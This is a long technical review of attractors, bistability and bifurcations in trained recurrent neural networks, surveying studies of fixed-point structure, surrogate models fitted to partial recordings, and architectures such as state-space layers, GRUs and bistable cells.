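Both eigenvalues are −1, so every disturbance eventually decays. But if x₂ starts at 1 and x₁ at 0, then x₁ = 10t e⁻ᵗ, which rises to 3.7 after one time constant before it decays. A small input therefore produces a large, temporary response in a system with only one stable state.

In a long chain of units where each drives the next, a signal can last for about as many time constants as there are units, even though every eigenvalue of the weight matrix is zero. An analyst who looks only at the eigenvalues would expect the signal to vanish after about one time constant.

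The eigenvalues of (J + Jᵀ)/2 show whether any disturbance grows at first. In the two-variable example, the larger eigenvalue is 4, so some disturbances initially grow at a rate of 4 per time constant. Such growth matters in a bistable network too, because it can take the state across the boundary between the two basins of attraction after a push that seemed too small to do so.

### Networks fitted to partial recordings

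When the weights are not available, a researcher can record some of the network's activity, train a substitute model to reproduce it, and analyse the substitute. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested this approach on two networks whose structure they knew. One stored a running total with a line attractor, and the other used a feedforward chain, which has no line attractor. They recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables.

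Both fits reproduced the recordings very well, and both showed a line attractor, with the longest time constant more than 64 times the next longest. For the chain, the line attractor was an artefact. A small model has too few units to form a long chain, so it can reproduce slow activity only with an eigenvalue close to 1. Qian and colleagues proved a version of this for a chain driven by noise. As the chain grows and the number of recorded units stays the same, the best-fitting model replaces the unrecorded part with a single unit that excites itself with a weight approaching 1.

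False attractors also appeared in nonlinear networks. When the original networks had non-normal, low-rank weights, the substitutes developed stable fixed points or cycles that the originals lacked. All four fitting methods tested produced the wrong attractor structure, and adding hidden units to represent the unrecorded ones did not correct it. But when the original had symmetric weights and a real line attractor, the substitute recovered that attractor even from 5% of the units.

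Fitted models can also recover the correct dynamics. *JEDI*, for example, recovered the ring-like arrangement of fixed points in a network trained on a memory task. Knowing the wiring helps. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), an unconstrained model of a simulated zebrafish circuit largely missed the input from one group of cells to another and relied on false recurrent activity instead. A model given a map of the possible connections between the groups, but not their strengths, recovered the correct interactions. An accurate fit alone does not show whether a model has recovered the correct mechanism.

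For an outside assessor of a closed AI system, a substitute fitted to partial logs is therefore weak evidence for a second stable state. It is also weak evidence against one, because a substitute can match ordinary activity and still be wrong about states the system did not visit while the logs were made. Qian and colleagues regard perturbing the original system directly as the obvious way to check a supposed attractor. The developer of an AI system could allow this without disclosing the weights, by providing an interface that lets the assessor save, restore and alter the complete state and run the model with the input held constant.

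With that access, the assessor can check a claim of bistability in a few runs. A claim that there is no second stable state is harder to check. Unless the architecture allows a proof, which requires the weights, the claim's reliability depends on how thorough the search was. The developer should report which inputs the search covered, how the starting states were chosen, the tolerance used and the longest cycle the search could have detected.

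## Which attractor structures training produces, and how reliably

Finding two stable states in a thorough search of a trained network is more surprising for some tasks than for others. Some tasks lead almost every network to the same arrangement of fixed points. With others, the arrangement depends on the learning rate, the length of a delay or the random starting weights. Distinguishing these two kinds of task requires more than one network, so researchers have trained hundreds or thousands of networks and compared them.

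### Discrete memory

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) compared four architectures: the plain recurrent network and three with gates that control what the network stores. They combined each architecture with two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

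One task was the three-bit memory. A representative network had eight stable states, one for each combination of bits, and saddles with one, two or three unstable directions. This is roughly what three separate switches would produce. Each switch has two stable states and an unstable one between them, so three switches together have 3³ = 27 fixed points:

- 8 stable states, at the corners of a cube
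- 12 saddles with one unstable direction, on the edges
- 6 saddles with two, on the faces
- 1 point with three, in the centre

These satisfy the counting rule from the previous section, since 8 − 12 + 6 − 1 = +1.

The researchers compared the *geometry* of the networks' activity by giving pairs of networks the same inputs and finding the linear transformations that made their activity most strongly correlated. By this measure, the networks fell into groups according to architecture and activation function. The researchers compared the *topology* by starting each network 100 times from just beside each of its fixed points and recording which fixed point it reached. This gave a graph of the transition probabilities between each network's fixed points. The graphs were very similar across all the architectures. A gated network and a plain one might therefore trace out cubes of different shapes,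 but with the same corners and the same routes between them.

The graph comparison works only for networks with equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers discarded every network that did not have the most common number. More than 90% of the networks had it. The share with all eight memories may be higher still, because a discarded network might only have lacked a saddle, or had one that the search missed. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each combination and kept the best settings, so the 90% figure applies to carefully trained networks.

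Training a network to store one bit therefore normally produces a switch, so finding a switch in such a network is not evidence of anything more elaborate.

### Evidence integration and text classification

In the same study, networks also learned to add up one of two noisy inputs, depending on context. All the architectures developed an approximate line attractor in each context. The plain networks stored the total in a single pattern of activity with an eigenvalue close to 1, while the gated networks spread it over several patterns and had many eigenvalues near 1. The arrangement of fixed points along the line also varied with the activation function, so the networks' solutions were less alike than for discrete memory. The review-classifying networks described earlier also had a line of slow points in nearly every combination of architecture and data set.

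One reason lines are so common is that they need only small weights, which standard training favours. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, show this with a linear network that receives a brief pulse and has to reproduce its size after a delay τ. Suppose the network stores the pulse in one pattern of activity that feeds back on itself with strength α. The pattern decays as e^(−(1−α)t), so the input weight has to be e^((1−α)τ) for the output to come out at the right size. The sum of the squared recurrent and input weights is then

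α² + e^(2(1−α)τ)

For a delay of five time constants, this is about 22,000 without feedback, 3.5 with α = 0.9, and close to 2 as α approaches 1. At α = 1 the pattern no longer decays, and the network has a line attractor. Qian and Pehlevan show that, under some simplifying assumptions, gradient descent from small starting weights leads to a similar solution.

The result changes if the network has to keep its activity low instead. The total squared activity of the single pattern is

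e^(2(1−α)τ) / (2(1−α))

which grows without limit as α approaches 1. Its minimum is eτ, or about 13.6 for the same delay. A chain of N units, each driving the next, can reduce the total to about πτ/N, which is 0.16 for 100 units. The signal stays tiny for most of the delay and is amplified just before the network has to report it. The drawbacks are large weights and much greater sensitivity to noise.

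A linear network cannot have two isolated stable states, so this analysis explains slow points but not switches. But it suggests that line attractors are common partly because of how researchers train networks. Qian and Pehlevan's earlier experiments, which penalised the usual solutions, support this. The resulting networks kept the relevant information in activity patterns that changed over time, and some did better than standard networks on difficult inputs unlike those in training.

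### Delayed responses

In other tasks the network has to remember something but gives its answer only at the end. Here the results vary much more.

*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021) begins with two-unit networks that follow the equation dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x). Each network starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) when t = 10. The researchers trained 10,000 of these networks from random weights and describe three kinds of solution. The state can settle at a stable fixed point near the target, follow a limit cycle (a closed loop that attracts nearby states) that brings it near the target at t = 10, or pass through the target and then decay to zero. All three are equally correct because the training error depends only on the state at t = 10.

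The first solution has a second stable state that the task does not require. Reversing the sign of every activation leaves this equation unchanged, so a stable point near (0, 1) implies another near (0, −1). A second stable state can be a by-product of the architecture's symmetry.

Turner and colleagues then trained 400 plain networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks. In *delayed discrimination*, the network receives two pulses, 5 to 24 steps apart, and must indicate which was larger. Some networks stored the size of the first pulse as a slow point and others as a limit cycle, with a different point or cycle for each size. The networks with limit cycles performed well even though the second pulse arrived at an unpredictable stage of the cycle. Their oscillation appeared in the output only when the researchers tested larger pulses and longer delays than in training.

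In *interval reproduction*, the network receives a "Ready" pulse and then a "Set" pulse, and must produce a "Go" pulse after an equal interval. To classify the solutions, Turner and colleagues ran each network for a long time from the states that the task's inputs could produce, then merged states with the same output and future into one node of a graph. Four graphs accounted for 93% of the 400 networks. In one type, the Ready pulse starts a countdown from the longest interval, and the Set pulse moves the state to an earlier point on the same path. If the Set pulse comes too late, the network produces "Go" without waiting for it. The solutions also depended on architecture, as the most common one among networks of one gated type did not occur in any of the 400 plain networks.

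Other researchers report similar variety. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds within network dynamics encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained thousands of networks on a working-memory task and found four mechanisms. One prevalent mechanism stored memories along slow stable manifolds rather than directly at stable fixed points. In the rhythm-switching networks discussed earlier, Yamaguti and Nakamura found that parts of the solution varied between training runs, but the units producing the slowest rhythm remained largely independent of the other units.

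### How training conditions select the mechanism

The largest study of this question is Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues' (2025) *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, based on about 80,000 networks. In its main task, the network receives one of two cues, waits through a delay without responding, and then responds on the matching output. Networks solved this with either slow points or limit cycles. In both cases, different units were active in sequence, and the two solutions looked much alike within a trial. After the trial, the limit cycle repeated the sequence, while the slow-point network settled into a constant state.

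The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, partly determined which structure training produced. In Kurtkaya and colleagues' demonstration with 100-unit networks and a delay of 160 milliseconds, a learning rate of 1 led to failure, 0.01 to a limit cycle and 0.001 to slow points.

A one-variable model helps to explain this:

dx/dt = x² + r

For a small positive r, the system has no fixed point, but it slows down near x = 0 and takes about π/√r units of time to cross this region, called a ghost. To wait for a time T, the network therefore needs r ≈ π²/T². A small change in r alters the delay by about T³/(2π²) times that change. Doubling the delay therefore makes the timing eight times as sensitive to r, so a training step that was safe for the short delay can overshoot for the long one. Kurtkaya and colleagues calculate that the largest workable learning rate for this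 mechanism scales as between T⁻⁴ and T⁻⁵, so doubling the delay would reduce it by a factor of 16 to 32. This may be why slow points become rarer as delays get longer or learning rates get higher.

The mechanism can also change during training, so what an analysis finds can depend on when training stops. One network with a delay of 150 milliseconds first developed a line of slow points, which then curved and finally became a limit cycle.

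A minor change to the task can change which attractor a network develops. In a simplified version with a delay of 30 milliseconds, a network ended at a stable point if the trial finished with its response. When it also had to keep its output at zero for 30 milliseconds afterwards, it developed a limit cycle. Across many networks, longer delays made cycles more common, and the zero-output period strengthened this effect considerably. Experimenters often choose how a trial ends for practical reasons, so an attractor found in a trained network may reflect that choice more than the kind of memory under study.

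### Why some studies find agreement and others do not

The 2019 study and the work of Turner and colleagues mostly concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Turner and colleagues suggest that the important difference is when the network must give an informative output. The three-bit memory must output all its bits at every step, and the integrator must output its total continuously. In delayed discrimination and the timing tasks, only the answer at the end matters, so many patterns of activity during the delay are acceptable.

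The best evidence for this explanation comes from context-dependent integration, a task that both groups studied. The networks that Turner and colleagues trained on it differed in degree but not in kind in their responses to unusual inputs. If the two groups disagreed only because of their methods, Turner and colleagues should have found distinct types of solution on this task too. They still offer the explanation as a conjecture. Researchers could test it directly by training two sets of networks on a single task, scoring the output continuously in one set and only at the end in the other, and comparing the fixed points.

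Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked at what makes solutions more or less alike. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: discrete memory, delayed discrimination, sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. Each condition had 50 networks, and training stopped only once a network had reached a fixed level of accuracy. The researchers then measured three kinds of variation:

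- For *behaviour*, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and measured how much the errors varied between networks.
- For *dynamics*, they fitted a linear rule to each network's activity and measured how different the rules were after the best possible rotation.
- For *weights*, they matched up the units of two networks as well as possible and measured the remaining difference.

Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics and behaviour more alike but their weights less alike. The researchers made tasks harder by adding inputs and outputs, lengthening the delay or adding a second quantity to report. When networks doing delayed discrimination also had to report the size of the difference between the pulses, they developed additional line attractors and their dynamics became more similar. This result fits the conjecture of Turner and colleagues particularly well.

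Settings that made the networks change more during training also made their dynamics more alike, but made their behaviour on longer trials more varied. Networks can therefore work in similar ways on the training task and still respond differently to new conditions. Larger networks were more alike in all three respects, as were networks trained with a penalty that favoured sparse or low-rank weights. Size may explain part of the contrast between the two earlier studies, since Turner and colleagues used at most 50 units and the 2019 study used at least 64.

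These measurements do not show whether two networks have the same attractors. The average difference could be low even if a minority of networks had a different arrangement of attractors, and Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several distinct kinds of solution to future work. A more demanding task also does not always lead to fixed points. The extra period at the end of Kurtkaya and colleagues' trials added a requirement and produced more limit cycles.

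### Many tasks in one network

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo trained networks to perform 15 tasks, with an input that indicated the current task. The networks reused a small set of "dynamical motifs", such as attractors, decision boundaries and rotations, across tasks. For example, tasks that required remembering a direction shared the same ring attractor.

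When activity could only be positive, each motif depended on a particular cluster of units, and removing a cluster impaired the tasks that used its motif. After an initial phase of training, the networks learned new tasks quickly by reconfiguring existing motifs.

Ordinary training on related tasks can produce an attractor that serves many of them. This sharing shows that a mechanism is reusable, but it doesn't show that the mechanism's current contents are available throughout the network, as they would be in a global workspace.

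### A planning network without the expected second state

The clearest case of missing bistability is in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026). They first built by hand a network they call a "spacetime attractor". Each unit represents being at a particular location after a given number of moves. Units excite each other if their locations can follow one another on a path, and inhibit each other if they represent different locations at the same moment. Constant inputs indicate the current position and where and when rewards are available. The network then settles into a state that represents a whole path.

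The hand-built network can have several stable states under the same input. When two routes to a goal were equally good, it settled on one in some trials and on the other in the rest. When one route was longer, it usually settled on the shorter one, but it settled on the longer one if its initial state was close to that plan.

Jensen and colleagues then trained five recurrent networks to choose the best moves in a maze where the reward at each location changed over time. The training did not require the networks to plan the whole path, and it penalized high activity and large weights. The networks nevertheless developed a similar design. The connections between units representing successive moves had a correlation of 0.91 with the map of the maze, compared with 0.72 for other mazes. Given such similar wiring, one might expect the trained networks to have several stable plans as well.

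Jensen and colleagues tested this with a maze that had two good routes of nearly equal value. The trained network settled on the better one. A weak push towards a location on the other route had no effect. A stronger push changed the entire plan to the other route, including steps that had not been pushed directly. When the push ended, the hand-built network kept the new plan, but the trained network returned to the original one. They conclude that without a push, the trained network has only one stable state.

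The experiment clearly shows that the alternative route was not a stable plan. It is weaker evidence that no other stable state existed, although the second-best route was the obvious candidate. Training may well have removed any stable inferior plan, since a network stuck on one chooses worse moves. Jensen and colleagues similarly suggest that a single stable state makes the network less likely to get trapped in a poor solution.

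The result also shows that a sudden response does not establish bistability. While the push lasted, the trained network behaved like a switch, with no effect below a certain strength and a complete change above it. An experimenter who stopped recording before the push ended could easily have mistaken the network for a bistable one.

### Results by task

The table shows how strongly the outcome depends on the task.

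| Task | Structure found | Networks examined | How constant the result was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | eight stable states with saddles between them | 2,880 (Maheswaranathan and colleagues) | over 90% had the same number of fixed points |
| Context-dependent integration | approximate line attractor in each context | 2,880 (same study) | found in all four architectures, with differences in detail |
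| Classifying reviews | line of slow points | four architectures on three data sets (the earlier study of sentiment) | nearly all combinations |
| Delayed discrimination | slow points or limit cycles | 400 (Turner and colleagues) | varied between networks with the same training settings |
| Interval reproduction | several types, some with limit cycles | 400 (same study) | four types covered 93% |
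| Delayed response to a cue | slow points or limit cycles | about 80,000 (Kurtkaya and colleagues) | depended on the delay, learning rate and end of the trial |
| Planning with changing rewards | one stable plan | 5 (Jensen and colleagues) | too few networks to say |

A network that has to report a stored bit continuously therefore almost certainly has a second stable state. When a network answers only after a delay, the task alone does not reliably show whether it has one, so the analyst has to examine the particular network.

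### A network trained on near-threshold targets

In *Fronto-parietal networks shape human conscious report through attention gain and reorienting*, Liu, Bayle and colleagues (2023) describe the closest match to an ignition experiment, a network they trained to detect faint targets. They had recorded brain activity through implanted electrodes in 13 people with epilepsy doing a similar task. A cue appeared on the left or right, followed by a barely visible target on the same side, one on the opposite side, or no target. Participants reported whether they had seen a target and where.

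The network had 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory, and received two noisy inputs, one for the left side and one for the right. A cue came first, and a target followed 300 milliseconds later in 80% of trials. After a delay, two outputs indicated whether there had been a target on the left or the right. The trained network's detection rate rose with target strength along a smooth S-shaped curve, like that of human observers.

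Liu and colleagues then grouped the units by how their average activity changed over time. Four of the five groups were more active when the network detected the target than when it missed it. One group of 20 units showed this difference from 140 to 750 milliseconds after the target appeared, and another group of eight units from 300 to 730 milliseconds. The time courses of three groups resembled those of matching groups of electrodes in the human brain, and did so more closely than those of an untrained network.

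The researchers also examined the connections between the groups and disabled each group in turn. Disabling either of the two long-lasting groups made the network detect fewer targets. Disabling a third group made it fail mainly when the cue had appeared on the wrong side, and it recovered if the target was strong enough.

These experiments show which units the network needs for detection, but Liu and colleagues do not report a search for fixed points, and their other results do not settle whether the network is bistable. The smooth detection curve could come from a switch, as with the hand-designed detector of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, or from a graded response. Averaging activity separately over detected and missed targets does not distinguish the two, because sorting the trials by outcome produces two different curves in both cases.

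The long-lasting activity is more suggestive. Each unit has a time constant of 100 milliseconds, so without feedback, activity at 750 milliseconds would be about 0.2% of its value at 140 milliseconds. The network must have sustained the difference in some way. But a single slow pattern with a time constant of several hundred milliseconds, or a sequence of units activating one another, could do this without a second stable state. The resemblance to brain recordings doesn't distinguish between these possibilities either. In the 2019 study, the activity of an untrained and a trained network could be more strongly correlated than that of two trained networks.

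The network gives its answer after a delay, so its task is among those whose solutions vary most. A simple, direct test for bistability would be to turn off the noise and run the network from two states, one saved late in a trial where it detected the target and one saved late in a trial where it missed. Even if the two runs converged, the time they took would show how long the network can keep a detection in memory. Liu and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could train such networks from many random initializations and measure how often a second stable state appears.

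## How a second stable state arises in training, and which architectures allow one

A network that starts training with small random weights usually has only one stable state. If it ends up bistable, the second state must have appeared during training. Training changes the weights in small steps, but the number of stable states is a whole number, so it has to change abruptly, in a bifurcation.

### How a stable state appears

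The single self-exciting unit shows the usual route:

dx/dt = −x + w tanh(x) + I

With I fixed at 0.1, the unit has one fixed point while w is small, with x above zero. When training raises w to ≈ 1.298, two more appear together at x = −0.52, one stable and one unstable, and they move apart as w keeps rising. This is a *saddle-node bifurcation*. In a larger network, the unstable point is a saddle. If w falls again, the two points merge and vanish, leaving a ghost, which is a region where x changes slowly.

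When the constant input I is exactly zero, the state x = 0 becomes unstable at w = 1, and a stable state appears on each side of it. This *pitchfork bifurcation* depends on perfect symmetry, and any nonzero I turns it into a saddle-node bifurcation.

Suppose each trial starts at x = −1 and the unit should stay there. The loss is the squared distance from −1 at the end of a very long trial. With w just below 1.298, the unit moves slowly past −0.52 and ends at 1.17, for a loss of 4.7. With w just above 1.298, it stops at −0.52, and the loss is 0.23. A tiny change in w therefore makes the loss jump. If the target were +1 instead, the same increase in w would raise the loss from 0.03 to 2.3.

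The gradient also diverges at the bifurcation. Just after the new stable state appears, it lies at about −0.52 − √(w − 1.298), a curve whose slope is infinite at w = 1.298. But if every trial started at +1, the unit would settle in the upper state on both sides of the bifurcation, and the appearance of the second state would not affect the loss.

### Loss jumps in ReLU networks

Eisenmann and colleagues recount that Doya pointed out in 1992 that a single unit can pass through a saddle-node bifurcation during training, and that this can make the loss jump or even make the target unreachable. One later study found large gradients at bifurcations, but another looked for a link between bifurcations and jumps in performance and found none.

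Eisenmann and colleagues proved two results for a class of ReLU networks of any size. The first concerns a bifurcation in which a stable fixed point moves to infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches 1. The gradient of the loss then becomes infinite for every starting state in that point's basin. A single unit illustrates why. While its activity is positive, it follows h(t+1) = a h(t) + b, with a fixed point at b/(1 − a). Raising a from 0.9 to 0.99 moves this point from 10b to 100b and increases its sensitivity to a, which is b/(1 − a)², from 100b to 10,000b.

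The second result is that the gradient goes to zero when a fixed point reaches the boundary where a unit switches on or off, and there changes its behaviour or disappears together with another fixed point. Training therefore has no gradient to follow just when the dynamics change.

They also trained a network to reproduce the voltage of a rodent cortical neuron. Its loss had several steep jumps. Using their search algorithm, SCYFI, they found that a bifurcation of the first kind had occurred at one of these jumps. The network had already been producing realistic voltage traces when its state suddenly diverged to minus infinity.

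One remedy is *generalised teacher forcing*, which replaces a fraction α of the network's state at each training step with a state inferred from the data. This multiplies the feedback by 1 − α. When r, a measure of the combined size of the recurrent weights, is above 1, any α between 1 − 1/r and 1 rules out the first kind of bifurcation. For r = 1.25, that range is 0.2 to 1.

These proofs show that certain bifurcations produce extreme gradients. They don't show that every jump in the loss comes from a bifurcation.

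### Memories that come and go

Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, tracked a network's attractors through training. The network had 81 units and learned by a Hebbian rule, which raises the weight between two units when their activities have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ. They presented six random patterns in turn, for 12 time units each, and repeated the cycle until time 6,000.

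The weights of such a network change as it learns, which makes its fixed points hard to define. Essex and colleagues therefore froze the weights at many moments during training, removed the input, and found the fixed points of each frozen network. Training time then plays the role that w plays for the single unit.

At first the only stable state was zero activity. At time 6.5 a pitchfork bifurcation made that state unstable and created two stable states. Saddle-node bifurcations added two more at 22.9 and another four at about 35.9. The new stable states came in pairs because reversing the sign of every activity leaves the equations unchanged.

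Many of these states did not last. At time 200, test runs reached only two attractors. Just before time 509, two later attractors merged with saddles and vanished, and about 13 time units afterwards two new ones appeared elsewhere. One pattern had its own attractor at time 500 but had lost it by time 2,000. Of the eight attractors at the end, four stored one pattern each, one stored a blend of two, and three matched no training pattern. With a second set of six random patterns, each pattern got its own attractor.

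Forgetting was therefore a bifurcation too, and Essex and colleagues found the same kind of bifurcation when they switched a trained network to new patterns. The network had symmetric weights and no loss to minimise, so the timing may be quite different under gradient descent. Even so, counting attractors in only one saved copy of a network can mislead, since a copy from slightly earlier or later in training may have a different number.

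### Sudden learning without a new stable state

It is tempting to read a sudden drop in the loss as the birth of an attractor. The single unit shows why this is unsafe. Keep I = 0.1, the start at −1 and the target of −1, but end each trial after 30 time constants:

| w | Stable states | x after 30 time constants | Error | x after a very long time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | one | 1.03 | 4.1 | 1.03 |
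| 1.285 | one | −0.48 | 0.27 | 1.15 |
| 1.32 | two | −0.69 | 0.10 | −0.69 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes before the second stable state exists. At w = 1.285, the unit's activity is only passing through a slow region, but the trial ends before it leaves.

Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, built a theory of sudden learning on this effect. They show that motion near a ghost reduces to the one-variable model that Kurtkaya and colleagues used for delays, here with κ in place of x:

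dκ/dt = r + κ²

Training adjusts only r. For positive r there is no fixed point, and a state that starts at κ = 0 follows κ = √r tan(√r t), which shoots off to infinity at time π/(2√r). The task is to output 0 until time T and 1 from T to 2T. If the output switches at the moment of escape, the loss is the length of time for which the output is wrong:

L = |T − π/(2√r)| for r ≥ r*/4
L = T for smaller r

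The best value is r* = π²/(4T²), where the loss is zero.

Learning is abrupt because the gradient has size π/(4r^(3/2)), which is small when r is large. If r starts at 10r*, the loss starts at 0.68T. With a small learning rate, the first 90% of the training steps reduce the loss only to 0.50T, and the last 10% reduce it almost to zero. In a simulation by Dinc and colleagues with T = 100, the loss dropped suddenly after about 1,500 steps. r stayed positive throughout, so no bifurcation took place.

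The same formula explains why learning can fail. At r* the gradient does not fade away but flips between +2T³/π² and −2T³/π², so r keeps overshooting. If r falls below r*/4, the output never switches on during the trial. Small changes in r then make no difference and the gradient is zero. Dinc and colleagues call this the *no-learning zone*. A single step from r* reaches its edge when the learning rate α satisfies

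α × 2T³/π² = ¾ r*, which gives α = 3π⁴/(32T⁵)

For T = 100 this critical rate is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Averaging the loss over time, as most researchers do, changes the T⁻⁵ to T⁻⁴.

Trained networks behaved much as the theory predicts. Dinc and colleagues trained a 100-unit network with rank-one weights on the same task. Its loss dropped suddenly as a ghost formed, and after every pass through the training data they found exactly one fixed point in the range they searched. But at a higher learning rate, the network went through a saddle-node bifurcation and then got stuck with an output of zero and almost no gradient, so here the bifurcation was a sign that training had failed.

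A single network can undergo a bifurcation and also form ghosts during training. On a task with two cues and a delayed response, a rank-two network's loss fell in two sudden drops. At the first drop, a bifurcation produced two attractors, one for each answer, but the network answered too early. At the second, a ghost formed for each cue and delayed the answer. A network with unrestricted weights also gained new fixed points first and a ghost later. These detailed analyses each cover one representative network, so they don't show how common each sequence is.

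Dinc and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to train more of the weight matrix, since unrestricted networks tolerated learning rates nearly 100 times higher than rank-one networks. The other is to use a gentler output curve from 0 to 1, so that a wrong answer still produces some gradient. Of 100 rank-one networks with a steep output curve, 48 were in the no-learning zone after 6,000 passes, and flattening the curve let them recover. Making it too flat stopped the networks from learning properly.

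Whether the loss falls suddenly or smoothly during training is not evidence of whether the network has become bistable. To find out what happened at a sudden improvement, the analyst has to search for fixed points using weights saved both before and after it.

### Updates that allow only one stable state

Training can create a second stable state only if the architecture permits one. Suppose that, for any given input, each step brings every pair of states closer together by at least a factor c, where c is below 1:

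|F(h, u) − F(h′, u)| ≤ c |h − h′|

There is at most one fixed point, because two fixed points would stay in place and could not move closer together, as in the earlier proof for rate networks.

The network also has at least one fixed point. When it runs from any state with the input held constant, each step is at most c times as long as the one before. If the first step has length d, the state can travel no further than d + cd + c²d + … = d/(1 − c). The state must therefore converge, and its limit is a fixed point. With c = 0.9 and a first step of length 1, that point lies within 10 of the start.

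A linear recurrence has the form

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B u

In a linear recurrent network with update matrix A, the difference between two runs with the same input obeys d(t+1) = A d(t), because the input cancels. If every eigenvalue of A has a magnitude below 1, this difference dies away, even if it grows at first, so all runs with that input end in the same state. Allowing larger eigenvalues doesn't create two separate attractors either, because if two different states were fixed, every point on the straight line through them would be fixed too.

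Many current sequence models use *state-space layers*, whose recurrence is linear. Linearity makes them fast to train because two successive steps, h → a₁h + b₁ and then h → a₂h + b₂, combine into a single linear step with coefficients a₂a₁ and a₂b₁ + b₂. A computer can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and get through 1,024 steps in 10 rounds. However, De Geeter, Lambrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelizable memory recurrent units*, point out that linearity also limits such layers to a single stable state, and that their memory of the past inevitably fades.

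Stacking layers with nonlinear functions between them doesn't change this. Under constant input the first layer settles, so the input to the second layer becomes constant and the second layer settles too.

In some models the coefficients depend on the input. The minGRU, a simplified gated cell, uses

h(t) = (1 − z) h(t−1) + z h̃

and computes both the gate z and the new content h̃ from the input alone. A constant input makes both constant, so the cell still has only one stable state. The input can slow the forgetting, though. With z = 0.001, a memory lasts about 1,000 steps.

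Feeding the output back through a nonlinear function makes a real difference. Take the linear layer h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + u(t), which settles at 2u for any constant u. Now let the model generate a sequence, so that each input is its own previous output, tanh(h(t)):

h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + tanh(h(t))

The fixed points are 0 and ±1.915, the same as for the self-exciting unit with w = 2, and the outer two are stable. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) describes models that work this way. They are linear during training, when real data supply each input, and can be multistable or chaotic during generation, when their own outputs are fed back as inputs. An analyst therefore has to say whether a test was run with the feedback loop open or closed.

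Fast training doesn't require linearity. Farsang and Grosu (2025), in *Parallelization of Non-linear State-Space Models*, train a nonlinear recurrence in parallel by forcing its Jacobian to be diagonal, so that no unit's next state depends directly on another unit's present state. A unit that excites itself meets this condition, so the condition alone doesn't exclude bistability. But their design also guarantees stable gradients. If that guarantee keeps the absolute value of every Jacobian entry below a fixed limit less than 1, then by the contraction argument the network can't have a second stable state.

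### What gated units can do

In a standard *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), the gates and the new content also depend on the present state, which makes the recurrence nonlinear. Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, worked out what very small GRU networks can do without input. In continuous time a single unit follows

dh/dt = (1 − z)(tanh(U r h + b) − h)

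where U is a weight, b a constant, and z and r are the update and reset gates. The factor 1 − z is always positive, so the update gate changes how fast the state moves but can't create or remove a fixed point. One unit has either one stable state or two, and passes from one case to the other through a saddle-node bifurcation.

If two units each act as an independent switch, the pair has four stable states and nine fixed points in all. Jordan and colleagues observed at most 11 fixed points, which they interpret as a system with five stable states. They could not say whether their catalogue was complete.

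They also found limit cycles. In one example, the recurrent weights rotated the state by a fixed angle and multiplied it by 3, and changing only the angle changed the network's behavior. At 60 degrees the network had one stable state. At about 47 degrees this state became unstable and a cycle formed around it, so the network oscillated. At smaller angles the cycle gave way to four stable states, which can store two bits.

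Jordan and colleagues could not train GRU networks to form a continuous attractor. Other researchers found lines of slow points in larger gated networks, but these only approximate a continuous attractor, so the findings are compatible.

### Cells built to be bistable

Some researchers build the second state in from the start. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) does this for existing architectures, by preparing networks to have many reachable stable states before they learn the task. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, designed a new cell instead. Each cell feeds back only onto itself and can hold a value on its own, as some biological neurons do. De Geeter and colleagues give a simplified version:

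h(t) = (1 − c) h(t−1) + c tanh(x(t) + (β + 1) h(t−1))

The cell has as many stable and unstable fixed points as the self-exciting unit with w = β + 1 given the same input, but their values differ because h stays between −1 and 1. The cell is therefore bistable for weak inputs when β is positive. But its recurrence is nonlinear, so the computer can't combine its steps in pairs.

De Geeter and colleagues avoided the problem with the *bistable memory recurrent unit* (BMRU), which moves directly to the state where such a cell would settle. The input determines a candidate ĥ and a threshold β. If |ĥ| reaches β, the state becomes +α or −α, matching the sign of ĥ. Otherwise the cell keeps its old state. Each step therefore multiplies the old state by exactly 0 or 1. This is still a linear operation, but the argument against bistability no longer applies because the multiplier can equal 1.

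In one test, networks had to remember a number for 300 steps while receiving noise. BMRUs had a mean squared error of 0.00, compared with 0.99 for linear recurrent units (LRUs), a type of state-space layer. BMRUs were worse at combining information. When two-layer networks read shuffled images of digits one pixel at a time, BMRUs reached 90% accuracy and LRUs 96%. Adding 1,216 blank pixels to the end of each sequence lowered accuracy to 83% for BMRUs and 55% for LRUs. A mixture of the two cells reached 95% without the blank pixels and 87% with them.

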